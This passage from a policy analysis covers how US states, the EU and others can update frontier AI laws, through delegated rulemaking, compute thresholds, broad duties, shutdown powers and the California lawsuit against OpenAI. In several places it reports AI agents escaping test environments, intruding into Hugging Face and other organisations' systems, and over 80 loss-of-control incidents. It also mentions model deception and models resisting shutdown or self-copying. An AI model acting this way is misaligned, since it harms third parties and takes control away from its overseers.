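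The Illinois law defines a critical safety incident in much the same way as California's, so it too would probably have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, which began three days after Pritzker signed the bill. If incident reporting does start in 2028, the delay gives Illinois legislators all of 2027 to fix the definition before any company has to apply it.

Opponents can use the same year to weaken the law, and Congress could preempt the audit requirement before the first audit report is written. Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect, because legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May 2026.

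## Letting an agency update the rules

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to decide which models companies had to report and to keep that definition current. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the department chose its own. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. California, New York and Illinois then wrote the same figure into their statutes.

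A legislature that expects a number in a statute to become outdated can use delegated rulemaking to let an agency change it without another vote. If the agency does nothing, the old number normally stays in force.

### How an agency makes a rule

In the US federal government, the process usually has five steps:

1. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency a power and says what it is for.
2. The agency studies the problem and drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, normally for up to 90 days.
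3. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency answers the important comments and publishes a final rule, often after a second White House review. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days if it is a major one.
5. Opponents can sue. A court can strike down the rule if the agency exceeded its power, skipped a required step or ignored important evidence. Congress can also cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

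States have similar procedures. In California, the public gets at least 45 days to comment, and the agency normally has a year from its first notice to finish the rule. The Office of Administrative Law then checks that the rule is clear, necessary and within the agency's power.

The EU's equivalent is the delegated act. Under the EU treaties, a law can let the Commission amend its "non-essential" parts, as the AI Act does for the compute threshold. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

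Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, the Commission consults experts from the member countries, adopts the change and sends it to Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

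This makes a delegated act much harder to block than an ordinary amendment. Four large countries can stop an amendment to the act itself, but stopping a delegated act takes a qualified majority in the Council or a majority of all members of Parliament. This happens occasionally, as in July 2019, when the Council rejected a delegated act on communication between cars that many governments thought favored Wi-Fi over 5G.

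The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the compute threshold, despite calls for an update. Kolt and colleagues point out that the updating mechanisms in the main AI governance frameworks, including the AI Act, do not specify what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, but the Act's phrase "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when to act, and it has good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

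The Commission has been quicker to use guidelines, which Parliament and the Council cannot veto. Its July 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 operations, a figure not in the act, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

### Three versions of the power in California

California's legislators considered two ways of letting an agency update their frontier AI rules, but settled on letting an agency only give advice.

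The vetoed SB 1047 had the most elaborate arrangement. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to update two compute thresholds, one for training a model and one for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation. The governor would have chosen five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

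The agency could not change the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) offered this as reassurance to small developers, since only "future legislative action" could alter the figure. But the fixed figure would also have made much of the agency's power useless. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. Lowering the training threshold below 10^26 would therefore have covered no more models. The agency could have narrowed the law by raising that threshold, but it could have widened the law only for fine-tuned models, which had a lower cost requirement of $10 million.

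In his veto message, quoted in an Assembly analysis on GovBuddy, Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical" and that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones. The vetoed bill's cost requirement supports his complaint. But the law he signed a year later gives agencies even less power to update it than the vetoed bill would have.

An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a more useful power. According to a July 2025 analysis on GovBuddy, the attorney general could redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027, and could replace computation with another measure, after considering whether developers could apply the definition before training and whether outsiders could verify it. The definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, came to pose a substantial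 catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send the legislature a proposal and could not regulate them without a new law.

A later analysis on GovBuddy shows that this power was still in the bill on 2 September 2025. Amendments on 5 September removed it, leaving the Department of Technology's yearly review. The department may recommend a definition based on what models can do, but only the legislature can adopt one.

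| Text | Who updates it | What could change without a new law | What would still need a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Compute thresholds; audit requirements | The cost requirements |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Attorney general | The definition of "large developer" | Covering small developers or those well behind the frontier |
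| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology, by recommendation | None of the definitions it reviews | Any change to those definitions |

Suppose a model that used 3 × 10^25 operations, and would cost about $21 million to train at the same prices, turned out to be as dangerous as the leading models. The agency in SB 1047 could not have extended the rules to it, no matter who built it. Under the July version of SB 53, the attorney general could have done so from 2027 if a large frontier company had built the model, but not if a startup had. Under the enacted law, legislators would have to amend the statute to cover the model.

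The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the legislature must adopt any update to the law's definitions. Some descriptions of the law obscure this. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), for example, warns companies that SB 53 has "a built-in mechanism to revise the key definitions", so a developer outside the law today might later fall within it. Companies can therefore follow bills in the legislature to see whether the definitions will change.

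### Why the attorney general lost the power

The September analysis on GovBuddy lists the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no separate reason for the removal. Wiener announced the removal at a hearing on 11 September without explaining it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

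Companies had an obvious reason to object, because the attorney general, who enforces the law, would have decided each year which companies the office could sue. Cost may also have mattered. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected its work under the whole bill to require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do that work without new funding. The amendments gave some of the work, including incident reporting, to the Office of Emergency Services.

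Supporters had defended the agency's power to update the rules by citing the expert group Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group had advised legislators to provide ways to update the thresholds and to replace the metrics they are based on. A yearly recommendation only partly follows that advice.

The department that recommends changes to the definitions is also badly placed to know when they are needed, because incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models go to the Office of Emergency Services. That office may, but need not, share incident reports with other departments, and it must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who specifically need them.

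None of the three versions would have let an agency rewrite the definition of a reportable incident, the provision that mattered most after the Hugging Face intrusion. But the July version of SB 53 had a broader definition. It covered theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and deception by a model without proof that it had materially increased catastrophic risk. It also covered a loss of control that damaged property, which would have given the state a better argument for requiring a report in July 2026. Legislators narrowed the definition in the same two months that they removed the attorney general's power.

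### New York and South Korea

New York gave its new office in the Department of Financial Services a general power to write implementing rules. Such a power usually covers procedures and details that the statute leaves open. It probably does not let the office replace the 10^26 threshold, which the legislature set itself. But the office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to require reports of near misses that fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. California's agencies have no similar power.

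New York's courts would limit the rules the office could make. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on such restrictions. If the new office required outside audits, a company could argue that legislators had removed that requirement from the RAISE Act.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions. To change the decree, the science ministry publishes a draft, normally for at least 40 days of comments, and the cabinet and president approve the final text without a vote in the National Assembly. The government could therefore update the threshold within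 months, but it could also raise it that quickly to help a Korean company.

### How long rulemaking takes

Agencies are often no quicker than legislatures, although the usual case for delegation assumes they are. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months, or almost eight years, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. By comparison, the EU took just over three years to pass the AI Act.

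GAO blamed OSHA's delays on added procedural requirements, changes in the agency's priorities and the strict standard that courts apply to its evidence. In a 2009 study of 16 rules from four other agencies, GAO found that a rule took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14.

OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals closely resemble compute thresholds, because both are numbers that new research can make outdated. OSHA adopted most of its limits in 1971. In 1989 it tried to update them all at once, with a rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible. Many of the 1971 limits still apply.

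Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in the *Duke Law Journal* in 1992 that federal rulemaking had "ossified" because courts demanded ever more elaborate justifications, and presidents and Congress kept adding analyses that agencies had to complete. He said agencies responded by making fewer rules, leaving old ones alone or turning to informal guidance. His evidence came mostly from the histories of particular agencies, including the federal auto safety regulator, which lost important court cases and shifted its effort from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars.

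In a 2010 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used more than two decades of records from the government's regular agenda of planned rules to test statistically whether added procedures reduced the number of rules or slowed them down. They found that the procedures generally did not stop agencies from acting, or from acting in reasonable time. In a 2012 study of the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, they called the evidence for serious or widespread ossification mixed and relatively weak.

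Richard Pierce, another administrative law scholar, replied that most rules are routine and that Interior's rules were a poor test of a theory about controversial ones. The findings conflict less than the dispute suggests, because the Yackees counted large numbers of ordinary rules, while GAO and McGarity looked mostly at important ones that powerful groups were likely to fight. An agency can issue hundreds of minor rules on time and still spend a decade on one that would cost an industry billions.

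A new compute threshold would be technically simple but worth fighting over. The experience of California's privacy agency gives some idea of how long such a rule could take. In November 2020, voters told the agency to write rules on automated decision-making. Preparation and argument took four years before the agency opened the formal process in November 2024, and it got final approval ten months later, in September 2025.

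Legislators can avoid some of that delay. SB 1047 set a yearly deadline for updates, but if an agency misses its deadline, the old number stays in force. Legislators would probably reduce delay more by specifying in advance what evidence would justify a change, because the agency and its critics would have less to argue about.

### What the courts allow

Three lines of Supreme Court decisions affect how Congress should write such a power.

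In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the Court recognized that Congress can expressly leave decisions to an agency, including how to define a particular term.

The wording of an AI law could therefore determine who controls its scope. If Congress regulated "highly capable models" without defining the phrase, courts would make the final decision about what it meant. If Congress instead regulated models "above a threshold the Secretary sets by regulation", a court would ask whether the Secretary had stayed within that power and given good reasons.

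Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set emission limits for power plants did not let it move electricity generation from coal to other sources. An AI regulator with only a general power to reduce risk would face the same objection if it required a license for every frontier model. It would be much safer from that objection if it changed a number that Congress had told it to change.

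*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned whether Congress can delegate such decisions at all. The Federal Communications Commission charges telecom companies to fund services in rural areas, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its taxing power by not capping the amount. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3, because the statute gave the commission enough guidance and limits. Under this ruling, Congress would not have to give an AI agency a maximum and minimum threshold, though the three dissenters would have limited delegation more tightly.

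The commission also relied on a private company to calculate the charges, and the Court accepted this arrangement because the commission kept control. An AI agency could similarly draw on a private standards body as long as the agency made the final decision.

A careful grant would name the definitions the agency may change, say whether it may raise and lower them, and list the evidence it must consider. The July version of SB 53 did most of this, although these federal doctrines do not control how California courts read state statutes. Even a careful grant will not prevent lawsuits. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a company can challenge a federal rule for six years after the rule first injures it, so a developer founded in 2032 could challenge a rule made in 2027.

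### Who controls the agency

Delegation can break gridlock, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the agency. In the worked example, the governor wants a strictness of 4, the chambers want 6 and 7, and the law's real effect has slipped to 4.2. Depending on their own preference, the agency head can restore it to 6 or lower it to 4, and no bill to reverse either change can pass. If the agency lowers it to 4, the governor will block any attempt to raise it. The legislature can undo the agency's decision only if it falls outside the range from 4 to 7.

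Which official holds the power therefore matters as much as how the law words it. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, whereas the Department of Technology is part of the governor's administration. At the federal level, a new president usually replaces the agency's head and can reverse its priorities.

Companies also have more influence over rulemaking than most people do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 public comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not seem to do the same for other groups. Some businesses may have sent better information. That would be an even greater advantage in frontier AI, where developers know far more about their models than any agency does.

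Elected officials can also press an agency to change its rules. In April 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom warned the state's privacy agency that its draft rules on automated decisions went too far, and the agency's board narrowed them before adopting them. Such pressure means that an agency does not decide on expertise alone, though whether the narrowing was healthy accountability or a retreat depends on one's view of the draft.

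An agency with enough staff still has an advantage over a legislature. It can study incident reports all year, while most legislators deal with AI for a few weeks and then turn to something else. It must also publish its reasons and answer criticism, which no legislature has to do before changing a number in a law.

To guard against capture, a legislature could let the agency tighten a rule by itself but require a vote to loosen it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced appears to do the opposite, allowing the agency only to raise its thresholds, which loosens the rule. But if ordinary models began passing a threshold written for exceptional ones, as in the EU, an agency that could only tighten the rule would be unable to raise the threshold without a vote.

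### A temporary power

American drug law offers a way to combine speed with a later vote. In the early 1980s chemists could alter a banned drug slightly and sell the new version legally while the government went through the ordinary process of banning it. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a substance temporarily, after 30 days' notice, when this was necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Such a ban now lasts two years and can be extended for a third. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

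In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used its temporary scheduling power to ban a whole class of substances related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban by statute when it was about to run out in 2020, and did so several more times before making it permanent in July 2025.

A similar power would suit the parts of an AI law most likely to need quick correction. With it, a California agency could have widened the list of reportable incidents within weeks of the July 2026 intrusions, and legislators would have had two years to keep, change or reject the new definition. The agency would have to show an urgent danger, so the power would be hard to use for routine updates to a compute threshold. Near the end of the two years, anyone who could delay a bill would have the same leverage as under any other law with an expiry date.

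## Broad duties and regulator judgement

A legislature can also word a duty so broadly that its practical meaning changes while the text stays the same. In March 1928 two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, and no statute required them to. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because reliable receivers had become cheap and a careful owner would have supplied them. The duty of reasonable care had come to include radios without any legislature amending it.

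The court also refused to treat common practice as a complete defense. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. So a court could still find AI developers careless even if they had all loosened the same safeguard.

American legislators have considered such duties for frontier AI and dropped them. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, required "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk, but the replacement text left out that requirement. California's SB 53 has no general duty either. The EU AI Act does have broad duties, requiring providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

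### Paying before or after

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow, analyses when broad legal wording is worth using. Kaplow uses "rule" for a law that settles what is required before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge or official to settle it afterwards. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to investigate the problem first. Standards cost more to use because people pay for advice on what a court might decide, and the court then has to investigate each case.

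Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 each time.

| Number of cases | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten every 50 cases | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 10,500 | 5,100 |

A rule that never needs replacing costs less than the standard after 100 cases, but one that lawmakers have to replace every 50 cases always costs more. In the long run, a rule that lasts for *R* cases costs 1,000/*R* + 1 per case, so it costs less than the standard only if it lasts for more than about 111 cases.

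Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, which favors standards for some duties. If ten developers each released three frontier models a year, a rule on safeguards would have to last almost four years to be worth writing. Anthropic replaced several of its early rules in little more than a year. Incidents are more common than releases, which favors a rule for reporting them. OpenAI alone told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If five developers each had 80 such incidents a year, a reporting rule would cost 1,400 a year even if it were rewritten annually, while a standard would cost 4,000.

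These figures cover only the cost of running the law. Kaplow also considered how people behave under it. Someone who finds legal advice too expensive may guess what a standard requires, so a clear rule that costs little to learn can produce better conduct even if it fits individual cases less well. Guessing is a smaller problem for frontier developers, who can afford lawyers, than for small businesses. The difference between rules and standards also shrinks over time, because each court decision makes the standard clearer for the next company in a similar position.

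### How much detail, and who supplies it

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this trade-off to frontier AI. They treat specificity as a spectrum, from a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that developers must train models with one named technique. They propose first setting a maximum level of specificity for each requirement, then deciding who should specify it. After applying this framework to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights and vulnerability reporting, they conclude that the right level of detail can differ between requirements.

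Legislation, regulation and voluntary standards can each supply part of the detail. For example, a statute could require developers to protect model weights from theft. A regulator could decide which attackers the protection must withstand, and a standards body could list suitable controls. If attackers found a way around one control, the standards body could revise its list without any change to the statute.

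Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI, perhaps with a few specific rules, and make the requirements more specific as they learn. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties should closely watch how developers comply, and governments should urgently build their capacity to regulate.

They list the assumptions behind this advice:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
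- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The least reliable assumption is that regulators who could not have written detailed rules can still judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A company with a reason to cut corners will argue that they are, and an official who knows much less may have to take its word. METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research claims suggests that outsiders can judge better when they see internal data, which Anthropic chose to provide. Without that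 kind of access, a broad duty would leave the company largely judging its own compliance.

### Designation, classified thresholds and emergency orders

The EU and the US federal government have also let officials use their judgment to decide which models the law covers, and California may let officials use theirs to decide when to stop a model.

| | EU designation | US executive order of June 2026 | California proposal |
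|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | State officials |
| What they judge | Whether a model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models | Whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Whether a model poses an imminent danger |
| Consequence | Binding safety duties | Voluntary early access for the government | Immediate halt |
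| Company's remedy | Reassessment or the EU courts | None created by the order | Court review while the halt continues |

Suppose a developer distills a large model into a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold, and the smaller model is unusually good at hacking. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate this model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission can update these criteria by delegated act.

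The list gives developers some guidance, but most of the criteria have no fixed weight or cutoff. One exception is reach, as the act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can challenge a designation in court, or ask the Commission to reconsider it after six months if it has new reasons.

Designation lets the Commission correct the compute threshold for one model without changing it for every provider. Its main weakness is that someone has to notice the model. Providers above the threshold must notify the Commission, but a provider below it may have no reason to do so.

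President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no compute threshold. Instead, agencies develop a classified way of measuring cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director determines what counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. The government can therefore adjust the threshold for coverage as quickly as it learns about new models. Keeping the measure secret also makes it harder for a developer to build a model that scores just below that threshold.

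Participating companies give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license. But the administration has kept the finished framework confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, so the public cannot tell what companies are expected to do or which ones have taken part.

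De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review such models but wants limits on its discretion. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will need a review. If the review deadline passes, the company should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Companies should also get written reasons and a way to appeal. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with classified assessment methods. A public screen for AI could work alongside secret tests in the same way.

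Her concern is partly about events during the eight weeks when officials were designing the framework. An export control order, she writes, shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Anthropic's customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a product they depended on. So although the review is voluntary, companies negotiate it with a government that can pressure them in other ways.

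### California's proposed shutdown power

California's November report proposes a more drastic power with clearer limits. Officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, UA.News reports. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily, but would have to obey in the meantime.

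Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. If cutting a model's internet access were enough, for example, they could not also stop people from using it offline. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

Under the California plan described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would remain responsible for containing their own models, and the state would step in only when a company could not or would not act. Companies would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist these steps or copy itself elsewhere. The article acknowledges that models already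 running on outside servers would be difficult to stop.

The power would probably have made little difference in July 2026. The recorded activity ended three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so officials probably would not have known about it in time to halt it. When another OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September, staff stopped the training run about two hours after noticing. Few governments could gather compelling evidence and issue an order that quickly. The power would be more useful in a longer standoff, where a company knew about a danger but kept the model running for commercial reasons.

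Such an order could also be a mistake. If an official misread an early warning, hospitals or banks might lose a system they rely on. The wording of the trigger reduces that risk, but judges would review the first orders with little precedent for what counts as "imminent" or "compelling". CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Becerra promised to work with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

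### Old law in new cases

Courts can update the law without anyone giving a regulator new powers. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that courts should do most of the updating. He describes a pattern dating back to the printing press, in which a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then legislation. Lawmakers have to guess where the technology is going, and the companies they regulate help shape the rules. Agencies can then update those rules only slowly.

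Dickinson prefers to rely on the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, and on other general law covering fraud, contracts, property and crime. The parties in a case bring evidence about something that has already happened, so the judge does not have to predict how AI will develop. Each decision guides later ones, but courts can depart from it when the facts differ. He thinks new legislation should be rare, modest and general.

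California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of this idea. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over its agents' intrusions, relying on two laws that predate frontier AI by decades. The Unfair Competition Law, whose language dates from 1933, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's Civil Code of 1872 defines a public nuisance as a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

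On the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. On the second, he argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes his summary of the duty: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place". No court has ruled on the claims.

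The suit came 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role and two days before Governor Newsom released his recommendations for changing SB 53. It concerns events that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. A new statute would normally apply only to what companies do after it takes effect, whereas a court can apply an old standard to conduct that has already happened. Other states may follow, as City & State PA (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws.

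But older laws can carry lower penalties than newer AI laws. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The more important request for safety is a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models.

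Public nuisance claims may also fail, because state courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of opioids. California courts, by contrast, upheld a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. But Santa Clara County filed that case in 2000, more than two decades after the federal government had banned such paint in homes, and the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million.

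### Acting before the harm

The lead paint case shows the main objection to relying on courts, which is that they usually act after the damage is done, sometimes long after. The prospect of paying compensation can still deter a company, but less so if it thinks nobody will trace the harm to it or if paying for the damage would bankrupt it.

Judges can act earlier by granting an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Bonta is seeking one, and advocacy groups have sued AI companies to freeze their models, according to a headline in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. Private groups face greater obstacles than Bonta does. In federal court, they must show that the threatened injury to them is concrete and imminent, which is hard for a disaster that has never happened. Since 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law has also required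 private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show that they lost money or property.

Bonta's case is also stronger because the July intrusion happened. He calls it "entirely foreseeable in light of OpenAI's choice" to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reports. Without it, he would have had to persuade a judge that an intrusion was likely, using evidence held mostly by OpenAI. He learned of the 80 incidents because OpenAI reported them to his office. Wider reporting duties would therefore help courts as well as regulators, which is a reason to have both general law and AI statutes.

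### Uncertainty, favoritism and expertise

No California statute specified how isolated OpenAI's test environment had to be. A developer that has to guess what the law requires may spend too much on precautions or abandon a useful experiment, while a bolder rival takes the risk and learns more. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle this uncertainty, and large companies probably can, but it is harder for a startup with one model and no legal department.

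Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by letting a regulator publish a list of optional measures that count as compliance, similar to the EU's Code of Practice. The regulator still has to keep the list current, but an outdated list does less harm than an outdated rule because companies can adopt better methods without waiting for a revision.

Discretion also lets officials treat similar companies differently. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson complaining that Bonta's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major lab has found. The number and seriousness of OpenAI's incidents could justify suing it first. But the attorney general chooses whom to sue, and Dickinson lists selective enforcement among the dangers of government power.

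The federal process gives officials more room for favoritism. They help select the trusted partners that get early access to covered models, but the order gives no criteria for selecting them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk, Tom's Hardware notes. This dispute does not prove that the later shutdown of Anthropic's models was retaliation, but outsiders have no good way to check without published criteria or reasons.

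A company may also win over the official who supervises it. An agency normally has to justify a new rule in public, but an official who accepts weak safeguards as "appropriate" may leave no public record. A later official can be stricter, but either one can change how the law is applied without a legislative vote. Broad wording can therefore keep a law current while making it easier to relax in practice.

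Courts are harder to influence in this way because the other side is present and judges usually give reasons. But companies that expect many lawsuits have another advantage in court, which the legal scholar Marc Galanter described in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). They can settle the cases they might lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. If AI developers did this, case law could shift in their favor even if no judge were biased.

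Officials and judges also know less about frontier models than developers do. The Semafor opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector and that the secret federal framework may conceal how little the government knows. Dickinson and Schuett and colleagues all think regulators know too little to write good detailed rules. Dickinson concludes that regulators should mostly leave the subject to general law, while Schuett and colleagues want them to supervise developers closely and learn enough to write better rules. Officials would have less to do under Dickinson's approach, but courts can call on experts only after someone has brought a case. If the first serious failure might be catastrophic, the government needs people who can recognize weak safeguards before it happens.

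## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks and to outside auditors

Legislators who doubt that they can write good technical rules can make companies write their own and then hold the companies to them. California, New York and Illinois all do this for frontier AI. Each state's statute requires a developer to write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom set up an expert group whose motto was "trust but verify", and the approach goes back to the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

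### The yearly cycle in California

Under SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. Applying safeguards
4. Reviewing those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
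5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update
7. Protecting unreleased model weights
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure staff carry out these procedures
10. Managing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models

The act sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could write that it hires outside testers only when its executives see a need, and the framework would still cover the topic.

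With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. A company that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document or misleads the public faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework.

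| Part of the system | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, tests and safeguards | The company | The same day, with up to 30 days to publish a material change |
| Schedule for sending the state summaries of internal-use risks | The company, by writing to the Office of Emergency Services | Days |
| Outside standards that frameworks draw on | Standards bodies | Months or years |
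| The ten topics, the 30-day rule and the maximum penalty | The legislature | Months or years |

After the July 2026 intrusions, for example, OpenAI could have amended its framework within a day to include a rule on isolating test environments, and the attorney general could then have sued if the company broke that rule. Legislators would have to pass a bill to require every large developer to adopt the same rule. The Illinois law has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

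### A lawful way to promise less

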